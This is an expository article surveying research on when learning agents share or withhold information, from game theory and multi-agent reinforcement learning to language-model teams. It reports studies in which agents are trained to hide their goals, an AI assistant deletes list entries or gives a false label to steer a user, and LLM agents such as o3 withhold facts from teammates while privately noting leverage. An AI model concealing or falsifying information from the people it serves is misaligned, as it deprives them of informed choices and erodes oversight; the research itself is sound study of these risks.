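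The prey learned to stay silent in every setting. It took longer to stop transmitting in the cooperative setting because all the agents shared one set of network weights, and the predators' rewards pushed those weights towards transmitting. The predators transmitted almost all the time in the cooperative setting, less often in the mixed one, and rarely in the competitive one. In the competitive setting, they transmitted mainly while they were all still searching, when shared observations could shorten the search for everyone. A predator usually stopped transmitting once it found the prey and had the information the others needed.

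This is good evidence of withholding, because predators and prey had the same network and the same channel but differed in who gained from the information. The channel evidently worked, since the predators used it. The competitive predators also show that one agent can share information and withhold it within a single game, depending on what it has just learned.

### Did the gate improve performance?

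IC3Net also gives each agent its own reward, whereas CommNet, an earlier system, trained all agents on their average reward and kept every message channel open. Singh and colleagues compared several combinations in the mixed setting, on a larger grid with ten predators. The figures are the average number of steps to finish, out of a maximum of 80.

| Reward | Messages | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | none | 77.4 |
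| Individual | none | 75.0 |
| Shared | always on (CommNet) | 76.5 |
| Individual | gated (IC3Net) | 52.4 |
| Individual | always on | 50.2 |

The improvement required both messages and individual rewards, but not the gate. In the mixed setting, a predator loses nothing when others arrive, so it has no reason to withhold messages, and the gate is just one more thing to learn. Individual rewards helped for a different reason than in the previous section. A shared reward aligns the agents' interests, but with ten agents on a large grid, it also makes it hard for each agent to tell whether its own actions contributed.

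The size of the improvement is uncertain. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) reran IC3Net on the same grid five times and got an average of about 75 steps instead of 52.4. Kaman attributes the difference to unreported tuning. Kaman did not rerun the tests of when agents open their gates, which used a smaller grid.

Kaman's own design replaces the learned gate with a rule based on beliefs. Each agent represents its belief about the situation by converting its hidden state into probabilities over eight categories. One agent transmits to another when their beliefs differ by more than a set threshold. On the large grid, the best threshold raised the success rate from 31 to 42 percent, but on a smaller grid no threshold beat IC3Net.

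The rule suits teammates but would fail against a rival. The prey knows where it is and the predators don't, so if the beliefs captured that difference, the rule would open the prey's gate when the prey had the most to hide. To apply the rule, the agents also need access to each other's previous beliefs, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. Kaman tested it only in games where the agents had no reason to withhold information.

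Other recent gates have the same cooperative purpose. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) trains pairs of navigating agents to save bandwidth, and counts a step as worth a message only if one agent was about to choose the wrong action and its partner knew the right one. IC3Net's gate can learn to withhold information because it responds to the sender's reward rather than the receiver's need.

### When using a secret gives it away

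Withholding messages doesn't help an agent whose actions reveal the same information. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) recounts how Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the basic theory of this problem in 1960s reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) uses three small games to show when an informed player should hide what it knows.

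The first can be told as a story about ore. One of two sites, north or south, contains ore, with equal probability, and only the scout knows which. Every day the scout digs at one site while a rival guards one. The scout earns 1 if it digs at the ore site while the rival guards the other, and the rival loses the same amount. The rival sees where the scout digs, but nobody tests the samples until the game ends.

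| | Rival guards south | Rival guards north |
|---|---|---|
| Ore in the north, scout digs north | 1 | 0 |
| Ore in the north, scout digs south | 0 | 0 |
| Ore in the south, scout digs north | 0 | 0 |
| Ore in the south, scout digs south | 0 | 1 |

If the game lasts one day, the scout should dig at the ore site. The rival has to guess, so the scout earns 1/2 on average. But if the scout does this every day, the rival knows where the ore is from the second day on and always guards that site. The scout earns nothing after the first day, and its average per day falls towards zero.

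Suppose the scout ignores what it knows and tosses a coin each day to choose a site. It digs at the ore site half the time, and since the coin reveals nothing, the rival guards the other site half the time on average. The scout earns 1/4 per day for as long as the game lasts. Over two days, both approaches earn 1/2 in total. From the third day on, the scout that ignores its secret is ahead.

A scout that knows which day is the last can do slightly better by tossing the coin until then and digging at the ore site on the final day. Its secret is useful only then, because the rival has no time left to respond. Over T days, the scout earns a total of (T + 1)/4.

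Slightly favoring the ore site doesn't work for long either. If the scout digs there two days in three, it earns 1/3 per day against a rival that is still guessing, which is better than 1/4. But after 21 days, a rival that picks the site where the scout has dug more often is right 94 percent of the time.

To see that no cleverer mixture would help in the long run, let p be the rival's probability that the ore is in the north. Suppose the scout will reveal nothing further, and digs north with probability x whatever the truth. It earns px on average if the rival guards south and (1 − p)(1 − x) if the rival guards north. The scout does best to make these equal by setting x = 1 − p, and then it earns

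u(p) = p(1 − p).

This is 1/4 when the rival has no idea, 3/16 when the rival is 75 percent sure, and 0 when the rival is certain. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so any hint, whichever way it pushes the rival's belief, lowers what the scout can expect from then on.

Aumann and Maschler proved that in a long game of this kind, the informed player's average payoff approaches the concave envelope of u, the same construction that gave the prosecutor's best rule. The proof works because the rival's belief can't keep changing forever. Once that belief has nearly settled, the scout's choices hardly depend on its secret, so the scout earns about what it would by ignoring the secret.

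### Changing the signs

Now suppose one site has an explosive mine instead of ore. The scout loses 1 if it digs there while the rival is guarding the other site. If the rival is guarding the mined site, the scout can't dig there and loses nothing. The payoffs are the same as before with the signs reversed.

The scout should now use its knowledge openly by digging at the safe site every day. The rival learns on the first day where the mine is but can't use that information, so the scout never loses. If the scout tossed a coin to hide what it knew, it would lose 1/4 per day. The curve is now −p(1 − p), which bends upwards, and its concave envelope is zero for every starting belief.

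The scout has a reason to hide information only if the rival can use it to reduce the scout's payoff. A conflict of interest alone isn't enough, since both games are zero-sum.

Sometimes the best policy lies between secrecy and openness. In another of Renault's examples, the rival has three actions and the state is A or B, again with equal probability. The scout's payoffs are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
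|---|---|---|---|
| State A, scout plays Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State A, scout plays Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State B, scout plays Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State B, scout plays Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the scout reveals the state, the rival plays Middle in A and Left in B, and the scout earns nothing. If the scout reveals nothing, the rival plays Right, and the scout's gains and losses average out to zero. The scout does best by revealing the state only partly. It picks a row at the start and keeps to it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and Bottom otherwise. A rival that sees Top then puts the probability of A at 3/4. It now loses 1 on average by playing Right, but it is still too unsure of the state to avoid a loss by switching, since it would also lose 1 with Middle and would lose 3 with Left. The case of Bottom is symmetrical, so the scout can count on an average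 of 1 per round.

These results assume that the rival watches every move and draws the right conclusions. Against a rival that never learns, the scout could dig at the ore site every day and keep earning 1/2. The evolved robots faced a similar trade-off, since lighting up at the food harmed them less once the others ignored the light. The theory also assumes that the informed player knows what its opponent initially believes. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that without this assumption, Aumann and Maschler's results no longer hold and the game may not have a well-defined value. Agents that meet unfamiliar opponents often won't know what those opponents initially believe.

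Researchers have since extended the theory to movement in continuous time. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) describes work on games in which an evader heads for a secret target while a pursuer tries to infer it, and notes that similar methods can handle games as large as football.

### Training an agent to hide its goal

A learner rewarded for each day's ore would first discover that digging at the ore site yields ore, and would discover the drawback only after its rivals had adapted. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) avoids the need for a rival during training by penalizing the agent directly for the information it reveals.

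In their experiments, one agent, which we can again call the scout, knows which of two goals is worth reaching. A second agent, the follower, has to work this out by watching the scout. The scout trains alone, and maximises

expected reward + β · I(A; G | S).

The last term is the mutual information between the scout's action A and the goal G, given its current position S. It measures how much an observer who knows the scout's habits can learn about the goal from the scout's next move. A positive β rewards the scout for revealing the goal through its actions, while a negative β penalizes it for doing so.

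The calculation is the same as for the influence reward, with the goal in place of the message and the scout's own move in place of the listener's. If the scout always goes left for one goal and right for the other, its move reveals one bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If it goes up for both goals, its move reveals nothing about the goal.

The first test used a five-by-five grid with the goals in the two top corners. The reward was 1 for reaching the correct corner and -1 for reaching the wrong one. With a bonus for revealing information, the scout moved sideways at once, towards the correct corner. With a penalty, it went up as far as it could and turned only when it had to. Both routes take the same number of steps, so hiding the goal did not delay the scout. With neither a bonus nor a penalty, it mixed the two routes at random.

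Strouse and colleagues then froze the scout and trained followers to watch it. Followers took about 30 percent longer to reach the goal when the scout had learned to hide the goal than when it had learned to share it. When the scout had been trained with no information term, followers' times fell in between, but closer to those with the sharing scout. An agent that has never had a reason to hide its goal may therefore reveal much about it just by pursuing it efficiently.

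In the second test, each agent had to collect a key before it could open a door, and the follower started closer to the doors. The scout could take the key to the correct door, which revealed its goal, or hide its goal by taking a longer route to a master key that opened both doors. Without the penalty, the scout always took the shortest route, and the follower beat or tied it nearly every time. With the penalty, the scout took the master key about half the time, and the follower beat or tied it in far fewer than half the games. The scout had learned to give up some reward in training, where it had no competitor, and this helped it when it later faced the follower.

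The robots and the prey became secretive because secrecy raised their scores, whereas Strouse and colleagues chose the sign of β themselves. Their results show that standard training can produce effective concealment without an opponent to practise against, but they don't show that agents would have learned to hide information on their own.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how much the information is worth to a rival. In the mine game, the scout could avoid the penalty entirely only by choosing sites in the same proportions wherever the mine was, so it would lose 1/4 per day to protect a harmless secret. A designer who uses such a penalty has to know in advance that the rival could do damage with the information.

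Later work sets a performance target and studies how much an agent can hide while still meeting it. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) train an agent to leave an observer as uncertain as possible about a secret, even if the observer knows the agent's policy and sees some of what it does. They prove that an agent that remembers its past can hide more than one that considers only its current state. This makes sense if leaks add up, as they did for the scout that leaned towards the ore, because what the agent can safely do next depends on what it has already revealed.

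## Why would an agent keep information from a partner with the same goal?

The robots and networks of the previous section hid information because rivals would have used it against them. Partners with a common payoff don't have that reason. One would expect them to share everything, since better-informed partners should make better choices.

Free information never hurts a rational person who is deciding alone. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) describes the classic version of this theorem, which David Blackwell proved around 1950. One source of information is more informative than another if someone who has only the first could reproduce the second by adding noise. For example, an exact thermometer is more informative than one that rounds to the nearest five degrees, because anyone can round the exact reading. Blackwell proved that the more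 informative source is at least as good for every possible decision, since a rational person can always add the noise and act as they would have with the less informative source.

### When information hurts a group

This argument fails when other people react to what someone knows. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that players in some games would prefer to give up relevant information, and that a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know about it. They credit the first point to Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), whose paper *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* studies how an informed outsider can influence a game by choosing what to tell the players.

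Information can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose two robots each own a patch of food, and a flood will destroy one patch, equally likely to be either one. The other patch will yield 4 units of food. A robot's reward is the square root of the number of units it eats. If neither robot knows where the flood will strike, both gain by agreeing to split the surviving food, and each gets 2 units, for a reward of about 1.41. If both see an accurate forecast before they make a deal, the robot whose patch will survive refuses to share. Each robot then has an equal chance of a reward of 2 or 0, for an average of 1.

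In a zero-sum game, by contrast, more information never lowers the informed player's equilibrium payoff. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) studied games in which, once the players have the information, one achievable outcome is at least as good for every player as any other. They proved that this outcome is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Common-payoff games always meet this condition, so more information never lowers a team's best equilibrium payoff.

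The result concerns the team's best equilibrium. Babbling can also be an equilibrium, so a team may have more information and not use it. Even a team that plays perfectly may have reasons to hide information.

### Hiding one fact to convey another

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI assistant that shares its user's goals would ever need to interfere with what the user sees. In the games it studies, the user and the assistant receive the same reward, and each sees only part of the world. Only the user knows the preferences that determine the reward.

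An action interferes if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but gave the user a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense. Suppose the assistant has to restart a computer, and the restart erases the error log. This counts as interference only if the assistant could have restarted the computer without erasing the log.

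In one of their examples, a user wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks for a list of available versions. Of the ten versions, some are available, and some of those are compatible with the user's other software. The user sees which versions are available but not which are compatible. The assistant knows which are compatible but can only delete entries from the list. Both get a reward of 1 if the user picks a version that is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

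Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. With the full list, the user has to guess and succeeds one time in three. If the assistant deletes every incompatible version from the list, the user always succeeds, even without knowing what the assistant is doing, because any remaining version works.

Emmons and colleagues proved that in this game every optimal pair of policies includes such deletions. The assistant hides some facts about availability because it has no other way to convey compatibility. Its problem resembles that of the scout whose lamp had too few colours, except that the assistant has to overwrite useful information already in its channel, while the scout's channel started empty.

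Emmons and colleagues also proved that the assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing that the user doesn't. It also doesn't need to interfere if its messages can include everything it has observed, since it can then leave the list alone and tell the user which versions are compatible. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

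### Judging the policy rather than the action

Whether the assistant reduces the user's information by shortening the list is debatable. To someone who sees a single deletion without knowing the reason, the shorter list is just the full list with a piece missing. But a user who knows the assistant's policy can tell that every version still listed is compatible, which the full list didn't show. That user can no longer tell, however, whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible. Neither list can be worked out from the other, so neither is more informative.

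Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies and accounts for what the user can infer from them. They prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere in this second sense. If the assistant in an optimal pair does interfere, it can switch to a more informative policy. The user can mentally add the missing noise and respond as before, so the pair does no worse. An even more informative policy might exist, so the proof picks the optimal policy that leaves the user least uncertain about the world.

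The second definition can also count doing nothing as interference. If the assistant knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the user would change only what the user knows, so under this definition an assistant that doesn't try it is interfering.

Interference leaves a user who knows the policy less certain, but the probabilities they assign are still accurate. A user who doesn't know the policy may wrongly conclude that the missing CUDA versions are unavailable, which is harmless for this installation but could matter when they set up a different computer.

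### Finding out what the user wants

Sometimes the user has information that the assistant lacks. In another example, a user chooses between two computers for a small job, and the assistant will later choose one for a bigger job. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand, but the assistant knows neither preference.

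Suppose both computers available today have ordinary processors, of different brands, and each preference is equally likely to go either way. If the user sees accurate descriptions, they pick their favourite brand and earn 1, but the assistant learns nothing about whether they want a graphics chip. The assistant then has to guess at the later choice, which is worth 10 if right and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant instead labels one computer as a graphics machine, it learns the user's preference about graphics chips, which matters more, from their choice. The user then gets their favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is always right, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

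The false label goes beyond withholding information, and an honest alternative would earn just as much. The user could choose the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics chips" and the second to mean the opposite, regardless of brand. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because the user and assistant would have to agree on the code in advance and the user would have to ignore a real preference between the computers. A channel from the assistant to the user doesn't help, since the user has the missing information. With channels in both directions, there is again an optimal solution without interference.

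The assistant could just ask. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about every one. One question would be enough here, though, so the example shows that the incentive can exist but not that it is common.

### Sparing a user who makes mistakes

The third incentive arises even if neither side has private information. For example, a user must choose between two options for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which option is better. A perfectly rational user would always choose correctly with either the page or the summary.

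Emmons and colleagues instead assume a Boltzmann-rational user, who chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βU). U is the option's expected value, and a higher β means a more reliable user. Such a user makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. For β = 1:

| What the user reads | Better option's expected value | User picks the worse option | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
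| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the difference is large | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the difference is small | 1 | 27% | 0.73 |

The two manual cases average 3.86, slightly less than the summary. The user does worse with the manual because it sometimes shows that little is at stake, and the model's user is careless in those cases. Emmons and colleagues suggest that users are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't include length.

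The summary's advantage is less than 2 percent and depends on β. At β = 0.1, the manual gives an average of 2.60 and the summary 2.39. In this model, leaving out detail helps users who are already fairly reliable and hurts those who choose almost at random.

### How much should the assistant hide?

To study the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and the shared reward is their sum. The user sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide any of the products, but it can't speak.

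We can calculate the average reward exactly if the user always picks the best-looking visible product. The assistant hides the products with the lowest second quality, or hides products at random if it knows nothing.

| Products hidden | Assistant knows nothing | Assistant knows the second quality of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
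| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Hiding a few poor products helps, but hiding too many wastes what the user knows. If the assistant could report the second qualities instead, the average would rise to 1.48, so hiding gives a little over half the gain that reporting would.

Simulations with Boltzmann-rational users showed the same pattern. An assistant that knew nothing did best by hiding nothing, and hiding helped more as the assistant knew more. When users chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect choosing for them, even though it knew the second quality of only two products.

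### When a better-informed user gets fewer questions

An assistant can also leave its user out of a decision by acting without asking. In earlier work on the off-switch game, a model of whether an AI lets a human shut it down, the human knew everything the AI knew. An AI that shared the human's goals could therefore always wait for permission without loss. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side sees only part of the situation.

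In one example, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files and can run it, ask the user for permission, or drop it. The assistant sees whether the code is type A or type B. The user knows something about the version of the operating system. All six combinations are equally likely, and the shared reward for running the code is as follows (not running it gives 0):

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
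|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only the first digit of the version. The assistant should then always ask. The user says yes on version 2 and no on version 1, for an average reward of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose the user sees the full version number. If the assistant still always asks, the user says yes on 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. The pair can do better if the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The user can then infer from the question that the code is type B, and so says no on 1.0 and yes otherwise, which raises the average to 8/6. With a better-informed user, the assistant asks half as often.

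The extra digit lets the user act on the hint. A user who sees only "version 1" and learns that the code is type B faces either −5 or 3, and has to refuse in both cases.

Garber and colleagues proved that more information can't lower the best joint reward in these games, provided the user draws the right conclusion from being asked. If the user ignores what the question implies, more information for the user can reduce the reward, so the assistant may do better if the user knows less.

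In some games, being able to send one more kind of message also makes the assistant ask less often. But if it can report everything it has seen, there is always an optimal solution in which it asks every time. In the example, it would report the code type and let the user decide, for an average of 10/6. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside examples built to show the effect.

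### Why neither agent starts talking

Agents in training often end up not communicating, which helps neither of them. As with babbling, neither agent gains by using the channel until the other does. Early luck can get them both to start, as it did for the urn learners, but even a small penalty for using the channel can prevent this.

Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, analysed a simple case. The sender sees one of two equally likely states and can say X, say Y or stay silent. The receiver can listen or not, and then guesses the state. Both earn 1 for a right guess and lose 1 for a wrong one. Speaking and listening each have a small cost. Before these costs, the average reward from talking is

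σ · λ · (p₁ − p₂) · (q_X − q_Y).

Here σ is the probability that the sender speaks and λ is the probability that the receiver listens. The sender says X with probability p₁ in the first state and p₂ in the second. The receiver guesses the first state with probability q_X after X and q_Y after Y.

Because the terms are multiplied, each agent's gain from improving its half of the code depends on how well the other has learned its half. In the simulations, p₁, p₂, q_X and q_Y all started between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither bracket could initially exceed 0.2. The receiver listened 75 percent of the time. A message was therefore worth at most 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03 at first, but would be worth 1 once the pair had a working code and the receiver always listened.

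Before the symbols mean anything, a sender penalized 0.05 per message would lose by speaking, so it learns to speak less. The receiver learns to listen less for the same reason. Both may stop before the symbols gain a meaning by chance. In the simulations, pairs that learned only from their own rewards succeeded less often as the penalty rose.

The problem goes away if one partner doesn't learn, because the other agent can learn the code from its fixed habits. Lőrincz and colleagues also let the agents see each other's rewards and work out which behaviour would suit them both. This usually worked, even when messages carried a high penalty. But when both agents tried to anticipate how the other would respond to their own strategy, they agreed on a code only about half the time.

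Agents can also fail to communicate when sending a message carries no penalty. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if one action is clearly best without any message, a receiver should ignore messages that are only slightly informative. Suppose the food is in the north on 40 percent of mornings and at each of the other three sites on 20 percent. Without a message, the partner drives north. A red lamp gives it a reason to go east only if the scout shows red more than twice as often for east as for north. With any weaker pattern, the partner still drives north, so the scout gets no reward for starting one. Training methods often add a small reward for randomness to keep agents exploring, and this pushes an unused signal back towards noise.

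Exploration can also make an existing code less precise, as it did for the scout that started out fully honest. Language models don't have to invent a code because they begin with a shared language.

### Pushing agents to speak and to listen

Eccles and colleagues tried to break the deadlock by rewarding agents for using the channel, whether or not doing so helped with the task. A signalling bias rewards the sender for sending different messages in different situations. A listening bias rewards the receiver for acting differently than it would without messages. Either bias gives the rewarded agent's partner something to learn from.

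They tested the biases on two cooperative tasks. In the first, the sender sees an image of a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 messages. The receiver sees another digit and has to name the sum of the two digits. Both earn a reward of 1 if the answer is right. Without communication, the agents can average at most about 0.1.

In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search slowly. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored more than 13, the highest final score among 50 runs without a channel. Each row of the table summarises 50 runs per task.

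| Bias | Digits: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.5 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.9 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.2 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.1 |

The agents had identical interests in every run and sending messages carried no penalty, so their silence in the digit runs without biases was a failure of learning. Successful runs with both biases averaged a reward of 0.98 on the digit task, out of a maximum of 1.

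Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, the method that had improved results in the apple-collecting games. It produced no successful runs on the digit task and no significant gain in Treasure Hunt. They explain that a sender can maximise its influence over a given receiver without its messages depending on what it has seen, a dependence that the signalling bias does reward.

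Even successful pairs often shared only part of what they knew. In the Treasure Hunt run with the median score under both biases, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether it had treasure, leaving its partner to search the other three. The partner did respond to the messages. When Eccles and colleagues replaced them with a constant signal for the rightmost tunnel, the partner reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101. The finder's narrow reports look like selective disclosure, but they reduced both agents' reward.

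### When agents have to find the channel first

The problem gets harder if the agents can communicate only in certain places. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze in which the sender knows which of two exits is correct and the receiver has to choose one. Messages get through only when both agents are in working phone booths. The reward is 1 for the right exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing averages 0.25.

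Lo and colleagues tested five existing training methods, including one that rewards influence and two that use information about the whole maze during training. None of them got the sender to a working booth within the time limit, and all five ended up at 0.25. Walking to a booth brings no reward until both agents are there and have a code, and they can't develop a code until they meet there.

Their own method splits the task into two stages. In the first, the sender earns a bonus for being where its actions can change what the receiver observes. The bonus is the mutual information between the sender's action and the receiver's observation, which is zero anywhere outside a working booth. The sender learned to reach the booth by the shortest route. In the second stage, the agents develop a code with a training method that passes the receiver's errors back through the channel, so the sender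 learns how a slightly different message would have changed the result.

The full method scored well above guessing. When Lo and colleagues removed either the mutual-information bonus or the error feedback, the reward fell back to 0.25. The bonus also helped the sender choose between channels. It led the sender to a reliable booth further away, whereas with a flat bonus for visiting any working booth, the sender preferred a nearby one that sometimes lost messages.

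The method needs a simulator that can calculate how each action would affect the receiver, and Lo and colleagues averaged their results over only four training runs. Still, the experiment shows how completely an agent can withhold information even when nobody benefits.

### How can we tell withholding from failed learning?

In the phone booth results, five standard methods failed in a maze where the agents' interests were identical. So if we retrain silent rivals with a shared reward and they still don't develop a code, we learn little.

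A better test is to measure how much the sender would gain by speaking now. Eccles and colleagues measured how much more reward the best possible sender would earn with the current receiver than a sender of random messages would. They also measured how much the best possible receiver could gain by using the current sender's messages. In the unbiased digit runs, both gains stayed low throughout training, so neither agent had much reason to start communicating. If the sender's possible gain is high and it still sends nothing useful, it is missing out on reward, which suggests that learning has failed.

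When a sender withholds information deliberately, an informative message would change what the receiver does and lower the sender's reward. Researchers can test for this by replacing the sender's messages with full, accurate reports and checking whether the sender's reward falls. They should run the test both with the current receiver and after the receiver has had time to adapt, because a receiver that has learned to ignore the channel will ignore accurate reports too.

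Researchers could also add the signalling and listening biases until a code forms, then remove them. The same test could have shown why the apple-collecting agents were silent. Eccles and colleagues tested the biases only in fully cooperative games and warn that in other games, an agent pushed to signal or listen may become easier to exploit.

When an assistant deliberately hides entries from a list and this helps the user, researchers need a further test to find out why it helps. They could give the assistant a message channel and stop it from deleting entries. If the reward stays as high, the assistant was deleting entries only to communicate with the user. If the reward falls even though the user understands the messages, the assistant may have been hiding entries to spare the user a confusing choice, or using the list to find out what the user wanted.

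## Do language model agents share what they know with teammates?

A language model agent is a program that gives a language model a description of a situation, carries out the action or sends the message that the model chooses, and repeats this with the result. Two such agents already share a language, so they avoid the deadlock described in the previous section. If one still keeps a useful fact from a teammate, there must be another explanation.

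When an agent doesn't share a fact, it may be unwilling, meaning that it recognises a teammate wants the fact and withholds it anyway. It may be unaware that the teammate lacks the fact, or that the fact matters. Or it may be unable to communicate the fact, because it can't keep up with its messages or because the teammate misreads what it sends. A message log may look the same in all these cases, but the remedies differ. A bonus for sharing could change what an unwilling agent does, but it won't help an agent that has lost track of who asked for what.

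### A team with nothing to lose by sharing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents gain no advantage by withholding information. Ten copies of one model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 facts, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular facts. Once an agent has all four facts for a task, it can submit that task, earning $10,000 and receiving a new one.

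A public directory lists who holds which facts. On its turn, an agent can make requests, send facts and hand in tasks, all without limit or charge. It keeps a copy of every fact it sends. It can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the receiver's task but doesn't affect the sender.

Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others. Sending a fact helps the group but leaves the sender's own revenue unchanged. A purely selfish agent would therefore be indifferent, while an agent that gave any weight to its teammates' revenue would answer every request.

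The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing fact, answer every request, and hand in each task once it is complete. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy averaged slightly more, 204, because agents already hold more of the facts they need as facts spread. The table compares eight models' results, averaged over five runs each, with this ceiling.

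| Model | Tasks completed | Share of the ceiling | Requests answered | Complete tasks handed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 79% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 65% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 46% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 39% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 30% | 66% | 68% |
| o3 | 34 | 17% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 6% | 77% | 11% |

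The share of requests answered can exceed 100 percent because it includes facts that agents sent without being asked. The last column gives the share of tasks that an agent handed in once it held all four facts.

All eight models date from 2025, so the scores don't show how current models behave. The scores correlated only weakly (0.16) with general ability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In the most striking reversal, OpenAI's o3 completed a third as many tasks as the less capable o3-mini.

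### Automating half of the exchange

To find out where the teams lost tasks, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one set of runs, software asked the listed holders for every missing fact in every round, so the agents only had to answer and hand in tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and hand in tasks. The scores are again shares of the ceiling.

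| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash improved greatly when software made its requests, so its main problem was not asking for what it needed. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did nearly as well as possible when software answered requests for them, so they were able to ask for facts and hand in tasks. But when software made the requests and the models had to answer, none of the three reached 20 percent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models actively withhold information.

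### Withholding or overload?

The results for o3-mini don't fit that conclusion well. It answered 95 percent of requests at baseline, and a model that tends to withhold facts should have answered fewer. But if it tends to answer, better requests should have raised its score, as they did for the Gemini models. Instead, its score fell from 50 to 17 percent.

Overload could explain the fall. The software repeated its requests every round, so facts that hadn't arrived led to more and more messages. The o3-mini teams probably went from about 450 messages per run to about 800, based on the average number of messages per task multiplied by the number of tasks. To answer a request, an agent had to give the exact names of the recipient and the fact, along with the fact's value, while keeping up with its own tasks.

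When requests were automated, o3-mini answered 77 percent of them, but it handed in only 61 percent of the tasks for which it held all four facts, down from 95 percent. Unwillingness to share can't explain this drop, because both the agent and the group earn revenue by handing in tasks. Even at baseline, o3 failed to hand in more than half of the tasks for which it had all the facts. When software answered requests for it, o3 handed in all of them. Dealing with other agents' requests evidently interfered with its own work.

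If overload is the right explanation, the repeated requests are a more likely cause than the length of the prompt alone. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20, which also lengthened the directory, o3-mini still reached 47 percent of the new ceiling. Rerunning the automated version with each request sent only once would help test this.

### What the agents wrote about their plans

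In every round, each agent also wrote a private note about its strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39 percent of o3's notes, 8 percent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a fact as "a great bargaining chip". Words from trade and negotiation appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's notes and about once per 1,000 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

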